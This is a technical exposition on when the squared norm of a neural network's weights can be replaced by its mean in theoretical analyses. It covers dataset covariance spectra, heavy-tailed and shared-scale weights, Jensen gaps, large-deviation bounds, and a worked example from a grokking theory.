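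In photographs, neighboring pixels have similar values, so a few broad patterns of light and dark account for much of the variance. Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, measured the covariance eigenvalues of the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and CelebA. After about ten large eigenvalues, the i-th eigenvalue falls in proportion to i^(−s), with s between 1 and 1.5. Uncorrelated Gaussian data showed no such decay. As they added more noise to Fashion-MNIST, s fell gradually from about 1.25 to 0.

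If the power law held for every eigenvalue, the effective dimension would follow directly from the exponent:

| Exponent s | Effective dimension at d = 784 | Effective dimension at d = 1,000,000 | Relative standard deviation of wᵀCw at these two values of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal eigenvalues) | 784 | 1,000,000 | 5% and 0.14% |
| 1 | 32 | 126 | 25% and 13% |
| 1.25 | 11 | 15 | 43% and 37% |
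| 1.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 61% and 59% |

For exponents above 1, the sums of the eigenvalues and of their squares both converge, so the effective dimension has a finite limit. Higher-resolution images therefore add inputs but hardly reduce the fluctuation. Keeping the overlaps with the leading directions as separate unknowns helps more. For s = 1.25 and d = 784, removing ten directions raises the effective dimension of the remainder from 11 to about 110, and the relative standard deviation of its contribution falls to about 13 per cent.

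One bound for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs with 3,072 numbers each, does not rely on a power law. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that the 16 leading directions hold about 72 per cent of the variance. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is smallest when those 16 directions have equal shares, so the effective dimension is at most 16/0.72², or about 31. The relative standard deviation of wᵀCw is then at least 25 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for |w|². The true figure is probably higher. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) fits an exponent of 1.35 to eigenvalues 11 to 200. Extending this fit to all 3,072 eigenvalues gives an effective dimension between 8 and 9 and a fluctuation of about 49 per cent. This second estimate is rough because it depends mostly on the first ten eigenvalues, which the fit leaves out.

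The problem cannot be seen in the variances of individual pixels. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) notes that pixel variances in CelebA and in ImageNet patches are comparable across the image, although the eigenvalues decay roughly as a power law. Rescaling each pixel to variance 1 therefore changes little. Using weights of +σ_w/√d or −σ_w/√d, whose squared norm is exactly constant, does not help much either. With equal pixel variances, their data-weighted norm has relative variance 2/d_eff − 2/d, only slightly less than for Gaussian weights, because wᵀCw still contains the products w_iw_j for correlated pixels, which are absent from |w|².

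Activations inside a language model can be equally uneven. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small 12-layer transformer language models, in which each layer reads from and adds to a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. In the five models that trained successfully, the stream's effective dimension fell to about 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more in the last layer. For a newly initialized neuron reading these activations, the relative standard deviation of wᵀCw would be about 45 per cent in the middle layers and 17 per cent or less in the last, compared with 5 per cent for |w|². These are estimates, because the models rescale each vector before their neurons read it, which alters the covariance.

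The effective dimension can also change without visibly affecting performance. When Oskin trained models so that every layer's state could be read directly as a prediction, the effective dimension in the earlier part of the network fell from about 25 to 14. This corresponds to a rise in the fluctuation from 28 to 38 per cent, yet the models' scores on text prediction and two language tests stayed within the usual range.

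Published effective dimensions usually come from a finite sample, which biases them downward. For data with d equal eigenvalues and P samples, the estimate is about dP/(d+P), or half the true value when P = d. The bias is small for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The term "effective dimension" can also refer to a different quantity. *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* (2023) gives about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10, based on distances between neighboring images. These numbers estimate how many coordinates are needed to locate an image on a curved surface containing the data. A single curve that winds through all d directions has dimension 1 in this sense, but its covariance can have an effective dimension near d. The values 15 and 35 therefore should not be used as d_eff in √(2/d_eff).

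### Heavy tails

A distribution has tail index α if the probability that |w_j| exceeds t falls roughly like t^(−α) for large t. The variance is finite if α > 2, and the fourth moment is finite if α > 4.

If α is between 2 and 4, the variance of |w|² is infinite, so the formula (kurtosis − 1)/d no longer applies. Each squared entry still has a finite mean, so by the law of large numbers the ratio of |w|² to its mean tends to 1 as d grows. Convergence is slower, however, with typical relative deviations of order d^(2/α−1) instead of d^(−1/2). At α = 3 this is d^(−1/3), so reducing the deviation by a factor of ten takes a thousand times as many weights, compared with a hundred times as many for Gaussian entries. The largest squared entry is then of order d^(2/3), while the sum is of order d, so the share of the sum from any single weight vanishes in the limit.

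If α is below 2, the mean of |w|² is infinite, so there is no prior mean to substitute. The largest of d squared entries and their sum are both of order d^(2/α), which grows faster than d. For large d, the squared norm averages 1/(1 − α/2) times the largest squared entry. This factor is 2 for Cauchy weights, which have α = 1, so a single weight accounts on average for at least half of the squared norm, even when there are a million weights. Dividing the weights by d^(1/α) keeps the norm finite but does not make it constant. With Cauchy weights, the 90th percentile of |w|² across neurons is about 170 times the 10th percentile, while for Gaussian weights at d = 150 the ratio is 1.35.

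In the 1990s, Radford Neal saw a use for weights whose norm does not settle. In a wide network with Gaussian weights, each hidden neuron's contribution becomes negligible, so no individual neuron can represent an important feature. *Deep Stable neural networks* (2021) credits him with observing that individual contributions stay non-negligible when the weights come from non-Gaussian stable distributions. A distribution is stable if the sum of independent draws from it has a distribution of the same shape. The Gaussian is the stable distribution with index α = 2, and all the others have infinite variance.

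Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, extended the analysis to many layers. They divide each sum over a layer of n neurons by n^(1/α) and prove that the network's outputs approach a stable process, the counterpart of the Gaussian process that ordinary wide networks approach. (In a Gaussian process, the values of a random function at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.) Given the layer below, a pre-activation z has a stable distribution with scale σ, where

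σ^α = σ_b^α + σ_w^α · (average of |φ(z_j)|^α over the layer below),

and σ_b and σ_w are the scales of the biases and weights. The average on the right converges as the layer widens. A layer-by-layer mean-field theory is therefore still possible, but it has to replace an average of α-th powers where the Gaussian theory replaces an average of squares.

The shape of the distribution near zero does not affect this limit. Jung, Lee and colleagues (*α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks*, 2021) prove that any symmetric independent weights with tail index α below 2 give a stable limit with the same α. If the variance is finite, the limit is Gaussian, even if the fourth moment is infinite.

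Moderately heavy tails and sparse weights are intermediate cases. *Sparse Hanson-Wright Inequalities with Applications* (2024) notes that the standard inequality covers only sub-Gaussian entries and does not exploit small variances, and it proves versions for vectors with many zeros. If each weight is Gaussian with probability p and zero otherwise, each weight has kurtosis 3/p, so the relative variance of |w|² is (3/p − 1)/d. With d = 150 and p = 0.1, the relative standard deviation is 44 per cent. If p falls as d grows, so that the expected number of nonzero weights pd stays fixed, the relative variance approaches 3/(pd) and |w|² does not concentrate.

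### Networks whose weight norms stay random

Lee, Ayed and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, derived the wide-network limit for a large family of such cases. They give each hidden neuron j a random variance λ_j, shared by all its outgoing weights, and set the weight from neuron j to neuron k to √λ_j · V_jk, where V_jk is Gaussian. The only requirement is that the sum of the λ_j over a layer converges to a finite, possibly random, quantity. They prove that the squared norm of the weights entering a neuron then also converges to a possibly random quantity. This limit is constant exactly when the largest λ_j in the layer tends to zero, or equivalently when the largest incoming weight tends to zero.

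Two of their examples have the same expected sum of variances, 2, but behave in opposite ways. In the first, the variances λ_j follow an inverse gamma distribution with shape 2 and mean 2/n, where n is the number of neurons in the layer. Each weight then has a Student t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, whose fourth moment is infinite. The squared norm still converges to a constant, and the network has the same Gaussian limit as one with independent Gaussian weights.

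In the second example, λ_j is 1 with probability 2/n and 0 otherwise. About two neurons stay active however wide the layer is, and their number follows a Poisson distribution. If V_jk has variance 1, the squared norm has mean 2 and variance 6, so its relative standard deviation is 122 per cent. In 13.5 per cent of networks, no neuron is active and the squared norm is zero.

The limiting network is then a mixture of Gaussian processes. Given the λ_j and the hidden activations, the outputs are Gaussian, but their covariance differs from one random network to the next. For activation functions such as max(0, z), Lee and colleagues derive a recursion in which the variance at each layer is the variance of the layer below times a random factor, plus a bias term. This factor is constant in the ordinary Gaussian limit. The outputs of one network share these random factors, so the outputs remain dependent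 at infinite width.

Replacing the random factor by its mean gives the correct average variance of an output, because the conditional variance is proportional to the factor, but it gives wrong values for other quantities. In the Poisson example with one hidden layer, activation max(0, z) and no biases, the output for a given input has kurtosis 12 instead of the Gaussian value of 3. The output is also exactly zero in 37 per cent of networks, which has probability zero in the Gaussian limit.

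### A shared random scale

The norm of the coin-toss vector does not concentrate because all its entries share one random scale. More generally, let w = √τ·g, where g follows the Gaussian prior and τ is an independent positive random variable with mean 1 and variance v. The covariance matrix of w is still (σ_w²/d) times the identity, so the effective dimension is d.

But |w|² = τ|g|², and multiplying the second moments of the two factors gives

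relative variance of |w|² = (1+v)(1+2/d) − 1 = v + 2(1+v)/d.

Only the second term vanishes as d grows. If the standard deviation of τ is 20 per cent of its mean, the standard deviation of |w|² is 23 per cent of its mean at d = 150 and still 20 per cent at d = 1,000,000.

The squares of the entries are correlated even though the entries are not. The covariance of w_i² and w_j² is only vσ_w⁴/d², but the variance of |w|² includes d(d − 1) such terms, whose sum approaches vσ_w⁴ as d grows. For entries with equal variances and finite kurtosis, concentration requires the average covariance between different squares to shrink faster than 1/d². Correlations between the weights do not determine this average unless the vector is Gaussian.

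A histogram of all the weights in a layer can't show whether |w|² concentrates either, so one has to measure the norms of individual neurons. For example, the Student t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom has kurtosis 4. If every weight is an independent draw from it, |w|² has a relative standard deviation of 14 per cent at d = 150 and 0.17 per cent at d = 1,000,000. If the weights of each neuron instead share one scale τ, drawn from an inverse gamma distribution with variance 1/3, each weight still has the same t-distribution, but the relative standard deviation of |w|² is 59 per cent at d = 150 and 58 per cent at d = 1,000,000.

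Whether a norm converges also depends on which weights share the scale. In the inverse gamma example of Lee and colleagues, the weights leaving a neuron share a scale but those entering it do not. The norm of the incoming weights converges to a constant, while the squared norm of the outgoing weights is proportional to λ_j and has infinite variance.

Log-concavity limits how far a shared scale can vary. Boedihardjo and Xie (2026), in *Mixture and Separation of Log-Concave Measures*, study a mixture of two groups with the same mean and covariances bI and I. If |b − 1| is much larger than √(ln d/d) and neither group is negligibly small, the mixture cannot be log-concave. If both groups are log-concave, a quadratic rule also separates them almost perfectly. For Gaussian weights with mean zero, this rule can compare |w|² with a threshold. The logarithm comes only from their variance bound for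 quadratic expressions, and Letwin's bound removes it. In high dimension, the thin-shell theorem therefore does not apply to a weight distribution with even a small spread in scale.

A theory can handle a shared scale τ by keeping it as a variable. For fixed τ, the squared norm concentrates at τσ_w², so the theory can replace the norm by its mean at each τ and then average over τ. If τ is 0.5 or 1.5, as in the coin-toss example, and σ_w² = 0.5, the factor 1/√(1+2|w|²) is 0.82 in one half of the neurons and 0.63 in the other. The average is 0.72, and replacing |w|² by its overall mean gives 0.71, which matches neither group.

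## When a quantity that varies little may be replaced by its mean

Some formulas contain the average E f(r) of a function f of the squared norm r = |w|². Replacing r by its mean μ gives f(μ) instead. The two are equal if f is a straight line. Otherwise the difference depends on how f behaves over the values that r takes. In the network with d = 150 and σ_w² = 0.5, r varies by 11.5 per cent under the prior, and the resulting error is 0.3 per cent for one function and a factor of two million for another.

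### Smooth functions

Near the mean, f(r) is approximately f(μ) + f′(μ)(r − μ) + ½f″(μ)(r − μ)². The linear term averages to zero because r − μ has mean zero, so

E f(r) − f(μ) ≈ ½ f″(μ) Var(r).

For Gaussian weights, Var(r) = 2σ_w⁴/d, so the error is about σ_w⁴f″(μ)/d. The error shrinks as 1/d, although the fluctuations in r are of order 1/√d.

The single-neuron action of the error-function network contains the factor f(r) = 1/(1+2r). Its second derivative is 8/(1+2r)³, which equals 1 at μ = 0.5, and Var(r) is 0.0033. The average of f is therefore about 0.5017. Replacing r by its mean gives 0.5, which is 0.3 per cent too low. The error is much larger for individual neurons. A neuron one standard deviation above the mean norm has a factor 5.5 per cent below 0.5, and a neuron one standard deviation below has a factor 6.1 per cent above it. These deviations nearly cancel in the average, which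 leaves only the 0.3 per cent error.

Mathematicians call E f(r) − f(μ) the Jensen gap. By Jensen's inequality it is never negative when f curves upward. Gao, Sitharam and Roitberg (2017), in *Bounds on the Jensen gap, and implications for mean-concentrated distributions*, bound it from above and below using only the growth of f and certain moments of the variable. For 1/(1+2r), there is an exact identity:

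1/(1+2r) = f(μ) + f′(μ)(r − μ) + 4(r − μ)²/[(1+2μ)²(1+2r)].

Since r cannot be negative, the last term is at most (r − μ)² when μ = 0.5. The gap is therefore at most Var(r), whatever the shape of the distribution. The error is thus at most 0.7 per cent for Gaussian weights at d = 150, and at most 2.7 per cent for isotropic log-concave weights scaled to the same variance, whose squared norm can vary by 23 per cent.

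With structured inputs, the data-weighted norm wᵀCw replaces r, and the effective dimension of the inputs, d_eff, replaces d. If the mean is still 0.5, the relative error for 1/(1+2r) is about 1/(2d_eff), or about 6 per cent for CIFAR-10, whose effective dimension is roughly estimated at between 8 and 9. The approximation remains usable even at d = 2, where in the earlier example it corrects the replacement's value of 0.71 to 0.77, close to the true average of 0.76.

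In practice f(r) often multiplies another random quantity Y, and the theorist replaces E[f(r)Y] by f(μ)E[Y]. If Y is correlated with r, this adds an error of about f′(μ)Cov(r, Y). For example, let f(r) = 1/(1+2r) and let Y be w_1², the square of one of the weights in r. The correlation lowers the average of w_1²/(1+2r) by 0.7 per cent and the curvature of f raises it by 0.3 per cent, which leaves the replacement about 0.3 per cent too high. Removing w_1 from the norm before replacing the rest by its mean eliminates the correlation under the prior.

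### Singularities, kinks and thresholds

The second-order formula uses only the behavior of f near the mean, so it doesn't account for a singularity elsewhere. For Gaussian weights, the average of 1/r is exactly d/(d − 2) times 1/μ, the value that the replacement gives. The average is 1.4 per cent above this value at d = 150, but infinite at d = 2. More generally, the density of r near zero is proportional to r^(d/2−1), so the average of 1/r^k is finite only if k is less than d/2.

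With sparse weights even 1/r can have an infinite average in high dimension. If each of 150 weights is nonzero with probability 0.1, about one neuron in seven million has no nonzero weights, and its 1/r is infinite. A simulation of a few thousand neurons would almost certainly contain no such neuron.

For dependent weights, a bound on the variance of the norm says little about values near zero. Brazitikos and Milman (2026), in *Thin-Shell implies small-ball deviation via Gaussian tilts*, address this for isotropic log-concave vectors. With weights scaled to variance σ_w²/d, their result is

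P(|w| ≤ εσ_w) ≤ exp[−(d/8)(1 − ε² + ε² ln ε²)] for ε between 0 and 1.

At d = 150, the squared norm is below a quarter of its mean with probability at most 0.05 per cent. As ε falls to zero, the bound levels off at e^(−d/8), which is too weak to guarantee that the average of 1/r is finite. A separate bound of the form (Cε)^d, which also holds for all such vectors when ε is small, guarantees this for every d above 2.

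If f has a kink at the mean, the error is larger than the formula gives. For f(r) = max(0, r − μ), replacing r by its mean μ gives zero, but the average of f(r) is about 0.4 standard deviations of r, or 0.023 in the example. This error falls like 1/√d rather than 1/d.

The replacement does worse when f has a threshold at the mean. Let f be 1 if r exceeds μ and 0 otherwise. Replacing r by μ gives 0, but the average of f is 0.485 at d = 150 and approaches 0.5 as d grows, so adding weights does not help. If the threshold is at 1.1μ, the replacement again gives 0, while the true proportion of neurons above the threshold is 19 per cent at d = 150 and 0.4 per cent at d = 1500. The replacement is safe only when the threshold is several standard deviations from the mean.

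### The most extreme of many neurons

A layer contains N norms, and some of them lie far from the mean. The expected number of neurons more than k standard deviations above the mean is roughly N·e^(−k²/2), if factors that vary more slowly are ignored. It falls to about one when k = √(2 ln N). The largest relative deviation in the layer is therefore about

√(2/d) · √(2 ln N) = √(4 ln N/d).

For N = 700 and d = 150 this is 42 per cent. More precisely, the chi-squared distribution gives a largest squared norm of about 1.40σ_w² and a smallest of about 0.68σ_w² in a typical layer.

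These extremes hardly affect an average over the layer. The neuron with the largest norm has a factor 1/(1+2r) of 0.42 instead of 0.50, which changes the average over 700 neurons by 0.0001. But the extremes do matter for a claim about every neuron. Keeping all 700 squared norms within about 10 per cent of the mean requires roughly 2,600 inputs per neuron, whereas 200 are enough to reduce the standard deviation of a single squared norm to 10 per cent of the mean.

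Because the logarithm grows slowly, the largest deviation still tends to zero as N grows if d grows as any fixed positive power of N. In the limit that Rubin and colleagues use, N increases by a factor β and d by √β. With β = 100, the layer has 70,000 neurons and 1,500 inputs, and the estimate of the largest deviation falls to 17 per cent. If N grows while d stays fixed, the largest deviation increases without limit.

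An average can nevertheless depend mainly on extreme neurons if f grows fast enough. The exponentials in a posterior do this.

### Exponents that grow with the dimension

Suppose the formula contains the average of exp(d·g(r)), where g does not depend on d. Near the mean, g(r) is about g(μ) + g′(μ)(r − μ), and r − μ is roughly Gaussian with variance 2σ_w⁴/d. For a Gaussian X with mean zero and variance v, the average of e^(cX) is e^(c²v/2). Setting c = d·g′(μ) gives

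log E exp(d·g(r)) ≈ d·g(μ) + d·σ_w⁴·g′(μ)².

Replacing r by its mean keeps the first term and drops the second. Both terms are proportional to d. In the second, the variance contributes a factor 1/d and the squared exponent a factor d². Increasing the input dimension d therefore makes r more nearly constant but does not make the dropped term smaller relative to the one kept.

This approximation holds for small g′(μ). For a straight line, g(r) = λr, the exact answer follows from the chi-squared average that gave the earlier bound on large norms:

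log E exp(dλr) = −(d/2) ln(1 − 2λσ_w²),

provided λσ_w² is below 1/2. Above that value the average is infinite.

The exponential also defines a new, tilted distribution of weights, whose density is the prior density times exp(dλ|w|²), normalized. The weights are still independent Gaussians, but the variance of each changes from σ_w²/d to σ_w²/(d(1 − 2λσ_w²)). The squared norm therefore has mean σ_w²/(1 − 2λσ_w²) and the same relative standard deviation as before, √(2/d).

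| λσ_w² | Exponent per unit of d: replacement | With the second term | Exact | New center of the squared norm, in multiples of σ_w² | Factor that the replacement misses at d = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −0.250 | −0.188 | −0.203 | 0.67 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.112 | 1.25 | 5.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.347 | 2 | 2 million |
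| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.560 | 0.805 | 5 | 2 × 10²⁶ |

At λσ_w² = 1/4, the replacement omits a factor of about exp(0.097d). The norm varies as little in relative terms as it did under the prior, but it now concentrates around 2σ_w², so measuring only the spread of the norms after training would not reveal the error.

Norms near 2σ_w² have a probability of order exp(−0.153d) under the prior, but moving from σ_w² to 2σ_w² raises the weighting factor from exp(0.25d) to exp(0.5d). This gain of exp(0.25d) exceeds the exp(0.153d) loss in probability by the missing factor of exp(0.097d).

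The error is hard to detect by sampling from the prior. In a layer of 700 random neurons, the largest squared norm is usually near 1.4σ_w², but nearly all of the true average of exp(dλr) comes from norms near 2σ_w². The average over such a layer is therefore typically several hundred times too small.

### How fast the norm moves

The linear example is a case of a general identity. Under the tilt exp(dλr), the mean of r changes with λ at the rate

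d·Var_λ(r),

where Var_λ is the variance under the tilted distribution. Brazitikos and Milman derive the equivalent statement for tilts of the form exp(−t|X|²/2), without assuming log-concavity. The variance of a concentrated norm is of order 1/d, so the rate is of order 1, and a tilt of fixed strength λ moves the norm by a fixed amount in any dimension. For Gaussian weights, Var_λ(r) is 2/d times the square of the current mean m. Hence dm/dλ = 2m², and solving this equation from m = σ_w² at λ = 0 gives σ_w²/(1 − 2λσ_w²) again.

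Concentration limits the speed of this movement but does not prevent it. For any isotropic log-concave vector, Brazitikos and Milman show that tilting by exp(−t|X|²/2) leaves the mean squared norm at least e^(−4t) times its original value. For a Gaussian vector, the remaining fraction is 1/(1+t), or one half at t = 1. They also prove that a uniform exponential lower bound of this kind is equivalent to the uniform thin-shell bound.

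The norm stays near its prior mean if the exponent does not grow with d. For example, in the network with d = 150, reweighting by e^r moves the mean of r by only 0.0033, compared with a standard deviation of 0.058. The same happens in some theories of wide networks, where the large parameter is the width. *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks* (2026) studies the random covariance of a network's outputs as the number of channels, the counterpart of width, grows. This covariance concentrates around the same value under the posterior as under the prior, because the probabilities of its deviations are the same on an exponential scale. The paper interprets this as "laziness", meaning the hidden layers hardly adapt to the data.

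The scaling of the network can remove this protection. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (2024) describes how rescaling the loss and the outputs, in the mean-field convention, lets a wide network escape the lazy limit. The data term then becomes comparable to the prior term, so it is no longer safe to replace the quantity by its prior mean.

### The Laplace approximation and Varadhan's theorem

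The general rule comes from large deviation theory, the study of probabilities that decay exponentially. If the probability that r lies near s behaves like exp(−d·I(s)), then I is called the rate function. It is zero at the typical value of r and positive elsewhere, and the larger I(s) is, the faster this probability decays as the dimension d grows.

For Gaussian weights, it is the exponent from the chi-squared tail bound, rewritten with s = (1+ε)σ_w²:

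I(s) = ½[s/σ_w² − 1 − ln(s/σ_w²)].

Close to σ_w², I(s) is nearly quadratic and reproduces the Gaussian fluctuations of r. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008) explains that this quadratic approximation is reliable only for deviations of order 1/√d. At s = 2σ_w², it gives I(s) = 0.25 instead of 0.153, so the second term in the expansion improves the exponent in the table but does not make it exact.

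The average of exp(d·g(r)) is now an integral of exp(d[g(s) − I(s)]) over s. When d is large, the integrand near its maximum exceeds the rest so greatly that the maximum alone determines the exponent. This is the Laplace approximation. Varadhan's theorem makes it rigorous:

(1/d) log E exp(d·g(r)) → the maximum over s of g(s) − I(s).

*A basic introduction to large deviations* (2011) derives this in a few lines and notes that Varadhan's original version applies to bounded functions g. Unbounded functions need a further condition to exclude cases where the average is infinite, such as λσ_w² above 1/2.

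The replacement evaluates g(s) − I(s) at s = σ_w² instead of at its maximum, so the exponent it gives is never larger than the true one. Because I has zero slope at σ_w², the maximum can be there only if g also has zero slope there. In the linear example, setting the derivative of λs − I(s) to zero gives s = σ_w²/(1 − 2λσ_w²), which agrees with the exact calculation.

Even if g has zero slope at the mean, the replacement can give the wrong exponent. Suppose g(s) is zero up to just below 2σ_w² and then rises quickly to 0.2. The probability that s is near 2σ_w² falls like exp(−0.153d), but these values contribute a factor of exp(0.2d), so the average grows like exp(0.047d). Examining g only near the mean would not reveal this. If g rose only to 0.1, values near the mean would still dominate the average, and the replacement would give the right exponent. A small change in g can therefore make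 the dominant norm jump.

A theory of learning usually contains other unknowns besides the norm, such as the overlap m of the weight vector w with a target direction. Let r now be the squared norm of the part of w orthogonal to that direction. The action is d times a function of m and r, and it should be minimized over r separately for each value of m. This is the contraction principle of large deviation theory. An unlikely value of m arises in the least unlikely way, which may involve an unusual value of r.

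Set σ_w² = 1 and suppose the data multiply the probability of each pair (m, r) by exp(−dκm²r), where κ is a positive constant. Replacing r by 1 gives the action per unit of d as

m²/2 + κm².

Minimizing m²/2 + I(r) + κm²r over r instead gives r = 1/(1+2κm²) and

m²/2 + ½ ln(1 + 2κm²).

With κ = 1, the two expressions nearly agree at m = 0.1, a typical overlap under the prior when d = 150. At that d, the replacement changes the probability of this overlap by only 1.5 per cent. At m = 1, the expressions are 1.50 and 1.05, and the replacement underestimates the probability by a factor of exp(0.45d). The replacement can therefore describe ordinary fluctuations well and still be badly wrong about neurons that have learned a feature.

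An error in the exponent changes the distribution of m only if the error depends on m. If the data term were the sum of a function of m and a function of r, the missing factor would be the same for every m and would cancel when the distribution was normalized, although the predicted norm would still be wrong.

### The average of a logarithm and the logarithm of an average

The same issue arises in the physics of spin glasses, which are magnets whose atoms interact with random strengths. Their partition function Z is a sum of exponentials over all configurations of the atoms. The quenched average over the random interactions is E[log Z], and the annealed average is log E[Z]. If Z = exp(d·g(r)), the quenched average is d·E g(r), which is close to d·g(μ) when g is smooth. Varadhan's theorem gives the annealed average. Replacing the norm by its mean therefore amounts to using the quenched average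 where the formula contains the annealed one.

*Statistical physics of inference* (2015) illustrates the difference with a system of N variables. At inverse temperature 1, Z is e^(−N) with probability 1/N and e^(−2N) otherwise. The free energy per variable, −(log Z)/N, is almost always 2. For N = 100, only one system in a hundred has the larger Z, but that Z is e^100 times the usual one, so the annealed calculation gives about 1.05. As N grows, the annealed value approaches 1, even though systems with the larger Z become rarer.

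Physicists call a quantity self-averaging if, in a large system, it is almost certain to be close to its average. The free energy per variable usually has this property, but Z often does not. Likewise, |w|² is self-averaging under the Gaussian prior, but exp(dλ|w|²) is not. At λσ_w² = 0.1 and d = 150, the exponential's standard deviation is about 11 times its mean. For the coin-toss vector, even the norm is not self-averaging, because it has two typical values. *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians* points out that the average of such a two-peaked quantity is a poor guide to its actual values.

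*Statistical Physics* (2013) explains that typical realizations of the random quantity contribute most to a quenched average, while rare ones may contribute most to an annealed average. Physicists usually want the quenched average because the interactions in a piece of material are fixed. The annealed average is correct when the random quantity changes as quickly as the rest of the system.

For neural networks, the choice depends on which weights training changes. If training changes only the output weights, the hidden weights keep their random initial values. Their norms are then fixed, like the interactions in a magnet, and should be replaced by their typical value. If training also changes the hidden weights, their norms can depend on the data, and the posterior requires averaging the exponential itself over those weights. This is the annealed form, but the usual warning against it does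 not apply here. The training examples stay fixed in both cases.

### Conditions for replacing the norm

Before replacing r by μ, a theorist can check the following:

- **Distribution:** μ and Var(r) are the mean and variance under the distribution that the formula averages over. For a trained network this is the posterior, or the distribution that training actually produces.
- **Curvature:** ½f″(μ)Var(r) is small compared with f(μ), and f″ changes little within several standard deviations of μ. If the error is small but not negligible, adding this term corrects most of it.
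- **Irregular points:** any kink or threshold lies many standard deviations from μ, and the average near any singularity is finite and small.
- **Other factors:** any random quantity Y that multiplies f(r) has a small enough covariance with r that f′(μ)Cov(r, Y) is negligible.
- **Number of neurons:** the conclusion concerns an average over the layer. A conclusion about every neuron has to allow for relative deviations of about √(4 ln N/d).
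- **Exponents:** if r appears in an exponent h(r), then ½h′(μ)²Var(r) is well below 1. In the network with d = 150, the slope h′(μ) has to be well below 25. In addition, no distant value s raises h by as much as the cost d·I(s).

If only the condition on exponents fails, replacing r by its mean may still give the right distribution for the other unknowns, provided the missing factor does not depend on their values. Otherwise r must remain a variable in the minimization, and the action must include its rate function I(r).

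## A worked case: the norm in a theory of grokking

In 2022, Power and colleagues first reported grokking, the late jump in test accuracy, in networks trained on small arithmetic tasks. A slightly larger training set or a slightly narrower network can also lead to generalization that would otherwise never occur. Rubin and colleagues (ICLR 2024) study this second form. They treat grokking as a first-order phase transition, like the condensation of vapor into water, in which two states coexist and the system jumps from one to the other.

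Other researchers explain grokking differently. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking as the transition from lazy to rich training dynamics*, also study a two-layer network learning a polynomial. They find grokking without any penalty on the weights, and attribute it to a late shift from a regime where the features hardly move to one where they do. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) cites another account, in which the network relaxes slowly like a glass, without a phase transition. The paper argues that delayed generalization alone does not establish the order of a transition.

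The theory of Rubin and colleagues is a good case for testing the replacement of the weight norm with its mean. They write out the action of a single neuron before they make the replacement, so anyone can redo the rest of the calculation without that step.

### The network and its target

The network is the one-hidden-layer error-function network, f(x) = Σ a_i erf(w_i·x), with independent standard Gaussian inputs. Rubin and colleagues train it on the target

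y(x) = w*·x + ε[(w*·x)³ − 3(w*·x)],

where w* has length 1 and ε = −0.3 in their main experiment. The target has a large linear part and a small cubic part, and both depend on the same direction. The two parts are uncorrelated over the inputs, so a network can learn one without the other.

The cubic part is hard to learn with random, fixed features. The number of possible cubic functions grows like d³, and an infinitely wide network in the standard scaling treats them all as equally likely. Rubin and colleagues estimate that such a network would need about half a million examples at d = 150, whereas their finite networks start to learn the cubic part from 3,000. The linear part is easy to learn, and learning it turns the hidden weights towards w*, the direction the cubic part also depends on.

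Training uses Langevin dynamics and runs until the weights reach equilibrium. The noise has strength σ², and the weight penalties give the hidden weights their usual prior variance σ_w²/d and each output weight a prior variance of σ_a²/N. The theory depends on the number of training examples n and on σ² only through n/σ², so reducing the noise has the same effect as adding data.

Let f̄ be the network's average output at equilibrium. What remains to be learned is

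y − f̄ = b(w*·x) + c[(w*·x)³ − 3(w*·x)].

An untrained network has b = 1 and c = ε. Each coefficient goes to zero as the network learns the corresponding part of the target. In this model, grokking occurs when c starts to shrink after staying at ε while b fell.

### The action of a single neuron

Rubin and colleagues make three approximations to obtain a tractable action. They first decouple the output weights from the hidden weights, so that each neuron responds only to the average error y − f̄. They then replace sums over training examples with averages over the Gaussian inputs. Finally, they use the saddle-point approximation, with the input dimension d as the large parameter. All three become exact in the limit that multiplies N by β and d by √β, provided that n also grows and σ² and σ_a² are adjusted to match.

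The output weight of a neuron is Gaussian, and integrating it out leaves a term proportional to the square of the neuron's correlation with the remaining error. Write α for the overlap w·w* and r for the squared norm of the part of w perpendicular to w*, so that |w|² = α² + r. The correlations of erf(w·x) with the linear and cubic terms are already known, and combining them gives the action

d(α² + r)/(2σ_w²) − d(2u/π)F(α, r),

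where

F = [α²/(1 + 2α² + 2r)] · [b − 2cα²/(1 + 2α² + 2r)]² and u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN).

Rubin and colleagues call u the effective interaction. It measures how strongly the data influence a neuron relative to the prior, and it does not change in the scaling limit. The first factor in F grows with the neuron's overlap with w*. The second does too, because c is negative, and this growth reflects the benefit of helping to fit the cubic part. Both factors also grow when r shrinks, because a neuron with less weight in useless directions correlates better with the target.

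So the data term depends on r as well as on α. The authors acknowledge that they could carry out the saddle-point analysis in two variables, but argue that the dominant fluctuations are along w*. Appendix A.2 then contains the step in question: "By concentration of the norm, we replace α_⊥ by its average σ_w²". They have defined α_⊥ as the length of the perpendicular part, so they must mean its square, which is r. The prior term for r becomes a constant, and the action depends on α alone:

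d{α²/(2σ_w²) − (2u/π)F(α, σ_w²)}.

Plotted against α, this action is a curve, and the position and height of its minima determine which states the neurons occupy.

### Three phases of learning

When u is small, the curve has one minimum, at α = 0. Across neurons, the overlap follows a Gaussian centered there, somewhat wider than under the prior because overlap already improves the fit to the data. In this phase, which Rubin and colleagues call Gaussian feature learning, the network can learn most of the linear part of the target.

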